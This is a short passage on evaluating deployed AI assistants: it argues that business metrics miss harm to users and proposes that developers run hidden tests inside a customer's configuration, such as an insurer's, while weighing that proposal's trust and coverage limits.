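Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the usual business measures, such as clicks, speed and completed tasks, show whether a system serves the company but not whether it serves its users. For example, an assistant could close claims quickly because customers believe its wrong answers. This is their reply to the objection that deployers already test their systems directly and so don't need better evidence from developers. They favour standardising the testing deployers already do, which would also let one deployer learn from another's results.

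Developers could also test the model in a customer's configuration. An insurer, for example, would supply its system prompt, descriptions of its tools and a set of invented customer records. The developer would run its hidden prompts in that set-up and return the number of failures for each type of input, without revealing the prompts. The insurer would then have results for its own product, even from tests that are too dangerous to publish or that publication could spoil. A developer could automate much of this and offer it to small customers too.

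The insurer would still have to trust a supplier that benefits from good results. It could keep its own 400 cases private and compare the two rates, or ask for an independent evaluator to run the service. The service would also cover only the failures the developer thought to test for. An assistant that misreads a repair bill might pass every hidden prompt, and the insurer's own staff are more likely to notice the error.
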